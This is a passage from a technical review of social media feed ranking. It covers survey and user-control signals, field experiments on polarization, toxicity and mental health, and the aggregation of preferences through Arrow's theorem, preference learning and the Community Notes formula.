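None of the four results shows a conflict between better survey answers and user retention, which weakens the idea that platforms must lose users to listen to them. But the gains in retention are tiny. The TikTok figure is the only long-term one, and it measures a technical improvement to an existing survey model, not the effect of having a survey at all. Seven or 14 days is too short to rule out a reversal like those Facebook and YouTube saw after changes to content quality. Companies also choose which experiments to publish, and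 they probably would not have published one in which a survey hurt retention.

Users can be more satisfied with a product without using it more. In these tests, satisfaction and use may have risen together because the companies kept designs that improved both. A survey model that made people happier but cut their viewing by 5% might never have launched.

Methods meant to improve satisfaction can also end up being judged by engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data, tested for seven days on top of Kuaishou's survey-based model and, separately, on a model that learns from behavior. Every reported measure improved in both tests. The paper calls these measures "user satisfaction metrics", but they are retention, time in the app, watch time, video views, likes, follows, forwards and comments, and none comes from asking users whether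 they were satisfied.

### Buttons that few people press

A survey interrupts users with a question, and their answers may do more to train a model than to change their own feeds. User controls, such as "not interested" or "mute this word", are always available and are supposed to change what the user sees next. For example, Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) describes "Show More" and "Show Less" options that temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a reel and similar ones.

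Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. One reason may be that people don't know the controls exist or don't expect them to work. Prompting users or putting the control on every post can help, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

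Low use of a setting is poor evidence that people are happy with their feeds, because use can depend heavily on the default. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% turned the feature on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default, according to a 2021 internal document that later came out in a lawsuit. The second figure doesn't show that 35% wanted the like counts hidden, because many of them probably never noticed the setting.

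Even so, a button that few people press can improve everyone's feed if the platform uses the presses as training data, as it does with survey answers. At Facebook in 2022, users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. The company trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts a user would dislike. Adding those predictions to the ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and a measure of whether they led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. It also cut the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

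These effects are larger than most of those in the survey tests, and the survey answers are at least separate from the clicks that trained the model. The figures come from internal documents cited in the review, so outsiders can't check them. Still, they suggest that a click on the X is more informative than its rarity would imply. People may like a friend's post out of politeness, but they have little social reason to click the X.

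But people who press these buttons are not a random sample. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help their own accounts or advance a cause. If a hundred members of a political group all mark an opponent's posts as unwanted, a model may predict that other people will dislike them too. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, or consider how trustworthy each user's past reports have been. A random survey is harder to manipulate because nobody can choose to receive it.

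### Feeds that take requests in words

When a user presses a "not interested" button, the platform has to guess what they objected to. Someone who presses it on a video of a chef shouting at an assistant may be tired of cooking, of shouting or of that chef. Some participants at the workshop thought a language model could solve this by letting users explain. They also expected problems, because people who seldom press a button may be even less willing to write a sentence, and because the system needs to know a lot about each post to act on what users write.

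Meta has since introduced several features of this kind, including Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which launched for the Reels tab in the United States in December 2025. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and can ask for more or less of a topic, or type in a new one. By June 2026 the feature was available worldwide in English and covered the main feed, Reels and the Explore page, according to an updated version of Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Posts that appear because of a chosen topic carry a label such as "From Running", so users can see some of the effects of their requests.

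Threads, Meta's rival to X, lets users publicly request changes to their feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes a post beginning "Dear Algo", followed by what they want more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. The feature began in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom. The three-day limit suits temporary wishes, such as following basketball during the playoffs or avoiding spoilers for a series, much better than lasting ones. A person who wants fewer posts about alcohol would have to repeat the request in public every three days.

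Meta has brought similar controls to Facebook. Users can add and manage topics, and after they click "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked and let them answer in their own words. Facebook adjusts its recommendations within the same session. Free text could express preferences that a list of topics can't. For example, if people in the Twitter audit had removed politics altogether, they would have lost political tweets they wanted along with the angry ones. A request for "politics, but without the insults" is closer to what many of them seemed to want, but it would work only if Facebook can recognize insults.

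Meta's announcements include no data on how many people use these features, how much a request changes a feed, or whether the features affect satisfaction or retention. It is therefore unclear whether writing a sentence works better than pressing "Show Less", or whether more than a few percent of users will write one.

Even with usage figures, the platform would have to decide what to do when a user's words and behavior disagree. A man may ask for less celebrity gossip and then watch every gossip video he still sees. He might not really want less gossip, or he might want less and need help to stop watching. Meta says that Facebook combines the text of a request with all its existing information about what the person enjoys, which includes months of viewing history. The announcement does not explain how much weight one request gets against that history. If it gets little, the gossip will gradually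 return and the control will seem broken. If it gets a lot, a request made in a passing mood could change the feed for weeks, which may be why Threads lets requests expire.

An ordinary A/B test would measure such a feature poorly. If 2% of users write a request and then see 20% fewer unwanted posts, the average number of unwanted posts across all users falls by only 0.4%. A platform could instead delay the effect of requests by two days for a randomly chosen half of the users who write them. Comparing the two halves would show how many unwanted posts the requests removed, and the platform could also survey both groups on whether their feeds had become more like what they had asked for.

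## Does ranking by something other than engagement leave people better off?

The tests that platforms publish mostly track engagement, retention and survey ratings, so they don't show whether a different ranking makes people less lonely or less hostile to those who vote differently. Outside researchers have run randomized experiments on such questions, mostly with a browser extension that re-orders, hides or adds posts before participants see them. Participants use Facebook or X as usual, and the company doesn't have to cooperate. But an extension works only on a computer, so participants still see the ordinary feed on their phones.

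The experiments also use different measures of "better off". In one, people reported whether an article had left them better off. Others measured warmth toward the opposing party or symptoms of depression. A feed can improve one of these measures while making another worse.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came closest to testing a recommender built on each user's stated wishes. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles from a person's responses to the other 42.

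In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the 42 posts, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten. They were randomly assigned to get the article the models predicted they would most "actually" want, the one they would most "ideally" want, or a random one. Both kinds of personal recommendation beat the random article on every measure. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model a story about a paternity scandal.

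| Measure (1 to 7 unless a percentage) | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the "ideal" article also said they would pay more for the service.

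Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen it. This keeps the groups comparable but probably overstates the benefit in a real feed, where people can skip a worthy article, just as they can skip the documentary in the temptation model. As a rough calculation, if a score of 1 means no benefit, reading was worth 2.20 points in the "actual" group and 2.91 in the "ideal" group. Multiplying by the share who chose to read reduces these to 1.14 and 1.16, which are almost the same. For time well spent, the same method gives the "actual" article a higher score, 1.49 to 1.30. The calculation ignores what people do when they skip an article, which may be better or worse for them.

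The questions also overlap, since someone who says she would ideally read about retirement savings will probably say afterward that reading about them left her better off, whether or not she saves any more money. Both recommenders learned from survey answers rather than behavior, because "how much do you actually want to read this" is also a survey question, though the gap in clicks suggests that the answers track what people do.

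The experiment still shows that a system can learn something about people's aspirations from a few dozen responses, and that people recognize the articles it picks as better for them even though they enjoy them less. But each person received only one article, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would stick with a feed of such articles for a month.

### Less political hostility

The other experiments set the same goal for every user. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile political posts make people colder toward the other party. Trials that put Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds in 2020 had found no effect on polarization. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which switched X's algorithm on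 and off, also found none. But a chronological feed changes many things at once and can still contain plenty of hostility. Piccardi and his co-authors instead targeted the hostile posts directly.

A language model scored each political post on X for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

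The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and ran two parallel ten-day experiments, using the first three days of each as a baseline. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed for a random group and left the feed unchanged for the rest. In the second, with 529 people, it added such posts to the feeds of a random group.

On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer polarizing posts were 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Each estimate's confidence interval only just excludes zero, but opposite effects in two separate experiments make chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most could not have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

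People who saw fewer polarizing posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4) in short surveys inside the feed. A survey the day after the experiment, which covered emotions over the past week, showed no clear difference, so this effect was probably brief.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but this is only weak evidence that a platform could make the same change without losing engagement. In the first experiment, people in the treated group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The experiment was too small to distinguish these differences from chance, but losing a sixth of its likes would matter to a company.

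Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could test a new ranking there without an extension. Northwestern University describes an experiment in which 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three randomly assigned feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of politically extreme users and of people who post constantly.

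According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, this feed was meant to better represent the people in a user's network, without filtering out controversial subjects or selecting for a range of political views. By Northwestern's account, however, it did make toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

Users of this feed saw less toxic and outraged material than users of the engagement-based feed. They also judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts. Users of the engagement-based feed tended to underestimate how much those posts bothered others. After the election, users of this feed reported enjoying Bluesky more. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

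The result suggests that a platform can show less from its loudest users without making it less enjoyable for everyone else. But the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, and it is easier to beat than one that a company has tuned for years. Bluesky's users also lean left. The chronological feed gave people a positive experience too, so some of the benefit may come from dropping engagement ranking rather than from what replaced it.

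### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer test. They invited other researchers to propose ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 participants got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of these:

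- Uprank Bridging re-orders posts and comments, favoring those in which Google's text classifiers detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic does the same and also pushes down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the posts, mainly with ones that contradict expectations about a party, such as a conservative taking a "pro-choice" position.
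- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to topics in the user's feed, up to 15% of what the user sees.

In research on feeds, "bridging" usually means favoring items approved by people who tend to disagree. Only Diverse Approval is designed to do that, and it relies on a language model's estimate of approval, which the researchers did not systematically check.

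The table gives the change compared with the usual ranking. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
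| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarization measure compares people's feelings about their own party with their feelings about the other one, including how comfortable they are having friends from each. It fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is a small change. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, but this change was just short of statistical significance.

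Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's figure is the change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other. People in the Challenge also seemed to cool toward their own party, which narrowed the gap, so they warmed toward the other side by less than 1.5 degrees. It is debatable whether liking one's own party less is an improvement. Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100, which is easier to count as a gain.

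To measure experience, the researchers asked people whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something or seen content that was bad for the world on each platform. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that negative news is unpleasant and that these two rankers, which add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, may have displaced posts people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the rankers never went through a proper round of user testing. Add News also failed to increase people's knowledge of current events, which was its main purpose.

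Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best combination of results, since it clearly reduced polarization and did not clearly worsen experience. But the experiment was too small to show that any ranker reduces polarization more than another, so the order in the table may be partly due to chance.

The changes in time spent are small in minutes but sizable as percentages, because participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and under two on Reddit, counting only computer use. The pooled changes are roughly −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit. Across the three platforms together, time fell by about 2%, which could be chance. The researchers don't know why X differs from the others. If the increase there is real, X's own ranking was not maximizing the time users spent, and a platform may sometimes be able to reduce hostility without losing any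 of that time.

However, the pooled figures for time may not describe all five rankers. They match the paper's separate estimate for the two Uprank rankers almost exactly, and the simple average of the five effects on X is only +0.13 minutes. This is probably because the other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model compares people whose treatment began at the same time. The half-minute fall on X under Diverse Approval seems to have had little effect on the pooled figure.

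General well-being did not change. The researchers measured it by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04. Because the experiment was large, this is fairly good evidence that the rankers together neither helped nor harmed well-being by much. Support for political violence and empathy with the other side did not clearly change either.

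The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, because it would also cover phones, less polarized people would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. These arguments are reasonable, but the one about phones applies equally to the drawbacks. If Add News makes the experience slightly worse on computers, it may do the same on phones, where people use social media more.

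Many people dropped out during the six-month experiment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was about equal across the groups, so it shouldn't have distorted the comparison, but the results describe people willing to keep a research extension in their browser.

### Hiding toxic posts

Hiding only toxic posts is a cleaner way to test the effect of toxicity. In the summer of 2022, four researchers did this for six weeks with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. They used a browser extension that hid posts and comments if a classifier predicted that at least two in ten people would find them rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers describes the results in ProMarket.

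People engaged less, spending about 9% less time on Facebook each day and seeing fewer advertisements there. An index of time, reactions, posts, ad clicks and other activity on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit. Participants' own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid those, so a less toxic feed may also benefit other people.

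To test whether the fall in engagement meant people were worse off, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also measured welfare by asking how much people would want to be paid for a future task that involved reading similar posts, where a higher amount means they find the reading less pleasant. Some toxic posts lowered welfare by this measure, but the overall results were mixed. Curiosity can therefore draw people into a discussion even when they would rather avoid that kind of post.

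In a later experiment on mental health, two of the four researchers and new co-authors found that hiding toxic posts made readers worse off (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). Their main analysis covers 664 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit, including the control group. Some took part during the 2024 election campaign and others between May and September 2025.

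For 60% of the people who enrolled, the extension hid posts and comments that at least a third of readers would be expected to call toxic. (For half of these people, it also hid posts that treat an opposing group as inferior or less than human, but this made no detectable difference.) Toxic posts and comments fell from 7.75% of what people saw to almost nothing. Six weeks later, participants answered standard anxiety and depression questionnaires.

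Symptoms were 0.15 standard deviations higher than in the control group, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.25. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by about one point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of one or the other, which was 31% at the start of the study, rose by 12 percentage points.

To test whether missing posts alone might make a feed confusing or dull, the researchers split the control group in two. The extension hid nothing for one half and hid a similar proportion of posts at random for the other. If missing posts were the problem, random hiding should have raised symptoms too. Instead, symptoms were 0.08 standard deviations lower than with no hiding, a difference that could easily be chance. Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by 0.20 standard deviations compared with random hiding, which implies a rise of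 about 0.12 compared with an untouched feed. The result therefore does not depend much on which comparison is used.

The researchers' main explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A friend's furious post about a local election may be unpleasant, but the reader learns from it that the friend is around, what the friend cares about and what everyone is arguing over. Several other results fit this explanation. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from acquaintances rather than public figures or organizations. They rose by 0.17 for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but hardly at all for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organized by topic. The effect was also close to zero for political independents.

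This explanation is less secure than the main result. The loneliness figure is based on two survey questions and only on the second group of participants, about 170 people. Adding later answers from the first group reduces it to 0.21. The differences between kinds of users are associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds. The researchers also considered whether seeing others behave badly helps people feel good about themselves. Participants' view of their own qualities relative to other people's did fall, but the change was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

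Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues name three limits of their study. They measured effects on readers, but not on the people toxic posts attack or on offline violence. They recruited people who use social media on computers. The experiment also covered only weeks, although symptoms were still somewhat higher after twelve weeks. They reject the conclusion that platforms should stop moderating.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In an earlier study that the paper cites, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. It would be surprising if the harm from losing 8% of one's posts were larger than that benefit. The main analysis also includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout was similar in the treated and control groups.

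One ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge demoted toxic posts, which provides a partial check. Well-being among its users changed by 0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.06. A decline of 0.15 is well outside that range. But users could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, and a question about feeling cheerful measures something different from a questionnaire about symptoms. Both results could be right if readers need some exposure to these arguments and still get enough of it when the posts are demoted.

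### When the measures disagree

| Change | Engagement | Reported experience | Mental health or well-being | Attitudes to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article the person would "ideally" read | Fewer clicks | Less enjoyable, but people felt better off | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fewer polarizing posts on X | No clear change | Less anger and sadness while scrolling | Not measured | Warmer toward the other party |
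| Less influence for extreme users on Bluesky, compared with an engagement-based feed | No clear change | More enjoyment after the election | Not reported | More accurate view of what others accept |
| Five rankers of the Challenge, pooled | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X | Slightly worse | No change | Slightly less polarized |
| Hiding toxic posts, 2022 | Down | Mixed, in a separate experiment | Not measured | Not measured |
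| Hiding toxic posts, 2024 and 2025 | Not studied | No change noticed, but lonelier | Worse | Left to a separate study |

Engagement fell when people received articles that they said left them better off. It also fell when an extension hid toxic posts, and in the later experiment hiding those posts made people's symptoms worse. A company that saw only the fall in engagement could not tell whether the change had helped or harmed its users.

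Asking users can fail too. People whose feeds had toxic posts filtered out were no more likely than the control group to say that their social media experience had changed. The results of a survey about individual comments might even have supported the filter, since many people would probably say they didn't want a given rude comment. If they missed a sense of other people being around, that sense came from the feed as a whole, and a question about a single comment would not detect it.

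The clearest gains were in how people felt about the other party, and some of the benefit goes to other people. A man who becomes slightly less hostile to his neighbors may not feel any better himself. In the Challenge, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations while reported experience worsened by 0.038. These figures don't show which change matters more, because a standard deviation describes how much people differ on a measure, not how much an improvement in it is worth.

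None of the feed experiments ranked posts by what each user had asked for. They tested goals that researchers chose, and most participants had no say in which posts moved. So neither the experiments' successes nor the rise in symptoms is evidence about whether ranking by stated preference leaves people better off.

Ranking by stated preference and filtering out toxicity can select very different posts. The Twitter feeds that Milli and her co-authors re-ranked by stated preference contained about as many attacks on the other side as before, while the toxicity filter mostly removed posts of that kind. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts in the feeds of people who leaned toward a party favored that party, 11% favored the other, and the rest were unclear. The first two figures for X were 44% and 15%. A feed based on stated preferences might therefore have kept much of what these users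 seem to have missed. Like the re-ranked Twitter feeds, it might also have done little to change how readers felt about either side.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues propose giving readers more control by hiding toxic posts behind a warning with a "view anyway" button or letting people set their own toxicity threshold. They also suggest moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures. These approaches would match what readers want better than a fixed filter does, but the experiment did not test them.

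Readers' preferences also don't account for the person a comment insults or the people who might face violence that such comments encourage. A platform might reasonably hide the comment even if its readers would rather keep it and would feel slightly less lonely if it stayed. To justify hiding it, the platform has to weigh the readers' interests against other people's, and measuring the readers' own well-being can't determine how to do that.

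## How can the preferences of many people be combined?

Three friends are choosing a film to watch together. Each of them rates the three candidates from 1 to 10.

| Film | Ann | Bob | Cat | Average | Lowest rating | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 | 2 |
| Z | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6.67 | 3 | 3 |

Film Z has the highest average rating. Y wins under a rule called "least misery", which judges each film by the lowest rating anyone gives it. X wins under the Borda count, which gives a film 2 points each time someone ranks it first, 1 point for second place and none for last.

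Each rule ignores something that may matter. The average lets Ann's and Cat's enjoyment of Z make up for Bob's dislike of it. Least misery would choose Y even if Ann and Bob rated X 10 and Cat rated it 5. The Borda count uses only the order of the films, so Cat's 1 for X lowers its score no more than a 5 would. Least misery makes some sense for three friends, because one miserable person can spoil the evening for the others. In a shop where hundreds of people hear the same playlist, it would let one customer's low rating rule out a song that everyone else likes.

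The rules also go wrong in different ways. Under the average, Bob can get X instead of Z by lowering his rating of Z from 3 to 1, which cuts its average to 6. Under the Borda count, adding films can change the winner even if nobody changes their mind about the existing ones. Suppose the friends add two films that everyone rates 2. Ann and Bob rank these films last, but Cat ranks them above X. With five films, first place earns 4 points, and Z now beats X by 9 points to 8.

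### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such problems. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and he set two conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The group's order of A and B must also depend only on how each person orders those two, not on where they put C. Arrow showed that the only rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group ranking always copies the same person's.

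The example of the two bad films shows that the Borda count breaks the condition about C. Deciding each pair of films by majority vote satisfies that condition but may not produce a ranking. For example, if Ann ranks the films X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Cat ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

The theorem doesn't apply to the average because the average uses the size of the ratings as well as their order. But it assumes that a point from Cat means as much as a point from Ann. Suppose Cat gives the films 3, 5.5 and 7 instead of 1, 6 and 9. Her order and the relative gaps between the films are the same, but X now wins with an average of 7. The ratings don't show whether Cat feels less strongly or just uses the scale differently.

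### Predicting one person's taste from other people's

Collaborative filtering also combines many people's preferences, although it does so to predict what one person will like. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, therefore asked what Arrow's conditions would mean for it. They considered four:

- The system accepts any set of ratings and makes a prediction for every film that somebody has rated.
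- If all other users rate one film above another, the system predicts that this user will too.
- The predicted order of two films the user has not seen does not depend on other people's ratings of a third unseen film.
- The order stays the same if any user stretches or shifts their personal scale, as Cat did.

They concluded that, with at least three unseen films, only one kind of system meets all four conditions. It picks one other user, perhaps the one whose past ratings are most similar, and adopts that person's order of the unseen films. If that person hasn't rated some of the films, a second user's ratings decide those. Most recommenders instead blend the opinions of several similar people, which the result rules out.

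A designer who wants to blend opinions must give up one of the conditions. Pennock and colleagues weaken the last one by letting people shift their scales up or down while assuming that a gap of two points means the same for everyone. They show that the system must then predict with a weighted average of other users' ratings, as early recommenders such as GroupLens did. Another published method dropped the condition about the third film. It first compared films in pairs, which could produce circles like the one above, and then searched for the ranking closest to those comparisons. Systems that give negative weights to people with opposite tastes can break the second condition, because they may predict that a user will like what everyone else dislikes.

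Weakening the condition on scales seems to do the least harm, since a system can partly correct for people who rate high or low. The impossibility result may also apply in full only to new users who have rated nothing. For other users, the conditions let the system treat each neighbor differently according to the neighbor's ratings of films the user has already seen. The system could measure how widely those ratings spread, divide each neighbor's ratings by that spread and then take an average. Nothing in the four conditions seems to exclude this, and the published proof is only a sketch.

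A "dictator" is also less objectionable here than in an election. A system that copies the ratings of one like-minded stranger treats nobody unjustly, though it ignores what it could learn from everyone else. The designer can also check predictions against what the user later says or does, but can't check a group's choice this way because there is no later fact about which film the three friends wanted as a group.

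### How a personalized feed adds people up

Personalized feeds also face this problem. Each user gets their own ranking, but most platforms use the same weights for all users, or for large groups of them. They choose those weights by averaging results over many people, which can hide who gains and who loses.

Suppose an app has 90 light users who spend 10 minutes a day on it and 10 heavy users who spend three hours. A new set of weights cuts the light users' time by 6% and raises the heavy users' time by 4%. The light users lose a total of 54 minutes a day and the heavy users gain 72, so the average time per user rises by 0.7%. The company counts its test of the new weights as a success, although nine in ten people used the app less. If the company instead averaged each person's percentage change, it would find a 5% fall. Neither figure shows whether people were better off, but they would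 lead to opposite decisions about the weights.

Activity affects the training data in the same way. In this example, a tenth of the users produce two-thirds of the viewing time. If every minute of viewing counts equally in training, the model will fit the heavy users' habits best. An engineer can give each person equal weight instead, but then the model relies more on noisy data from people who left few records. Either choice decides how much each user counts, even if the engineers see it only as a technical setting.

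Pooled data can also mix groups that want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied models that learn from comparisons, in which people say which of two items they prefer. They call anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's inputs "hidden context". It may be the person's income, their mood or the standard they were judging by. They proved that a model trained in the usual way on such data, with comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, orders the items by

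Borda count of a = average probability that a random person prefers a to another item.

The engineers have in effect combined people's preferences using the voting rule that chose film X, though they may think they are estimating how much people value each item on average.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users get no value from this information, 20% get 20 units, and everyone gets 1 unit from the alternative. The grant information is worth four times as much as the alternative on average, but users prefer the alternative in 80% of comparisons, so the model learns to leave the grant information out.

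Learning from comparisons ranks items in the same order as their average value under some conditions, such as when people's departures from the average follow the same bell curve for every item. It fails, even with more data, when a few people care far more about one item than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons alone, because an answer shows which item a person prefers but not by how much. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous too. A small group that badly wants to see insults would then have more influence over what everyone sees.

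One remedy is to have the model predict a range of values for each item instead of a single number. Engineers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the item for reasons not captured in the model's inputs. On a dataset that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, the model's inputs explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 77% to 89% when each kind of judgment had its own model.

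Most feeds have a lot of data about each user, so less context is hidden than in the chatbot example. The problem is worse for new users and for survey models with few answers per person. A model with little data about someone will mostly predict what the majority would say.

### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

Bridging favors items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, sorts participants into groups by their votes on short statements and highlights statements that all the groups tend to support. The largest deployed example is Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

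Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method, using the system's original name. It doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. The software scores the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts user u's rating of note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is. The user's viewpoint, fᵤ, is a position on a line, which the software infers from past ratings, and fₙ is the note's position on the same line. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. Finally, iₙ is the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain.

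Ordinary recommenders use the same matrix factorization, but they use fᵤ × fₙ to find items that suit each person's viewpoint. Community Notes estimates that product so it can exclude it and judge the note by iₙ.

The software chooses the numbers that make

Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

as small as possible, with the penalties added up over all users and notes. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's good ratings, the software mostly credits viewpoint. The basic rule displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5. X's full system adds several related models and further checks.

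For example, suppose the software has already estimated from other notes that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and that they form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. It then has only two numbers to estimate for each new note. The table counts the "helpful" ratings, and all other ratings are "not helpful".

| Note | Helpful, camp +1 | Helpful, camp −1 | Share helpful | iₙ | fₙ | Displayed |
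|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| B | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| C | 20 of 20 | no ratings | 100% | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |
| D | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |

A simple vote would rank C first and treat A and B alike. Note C fails because nobody from the other camp has rated it. Its ratings are equally consistent with a good note and a partisan one, and because the model penalizes iₙ more heavily, it attributes them to viewpoint.

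In this example, iₙ is close to the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus μ. The two camps therefore count equally, even if one has more raters. The formula is also less strict than the usual description, which is that both sides must find the note helpful. If all ten people in one camp approve of a note, it is displayed when only five of the ten in the other camp approve. With four, iₙ would be 0.397, just below the threshold.

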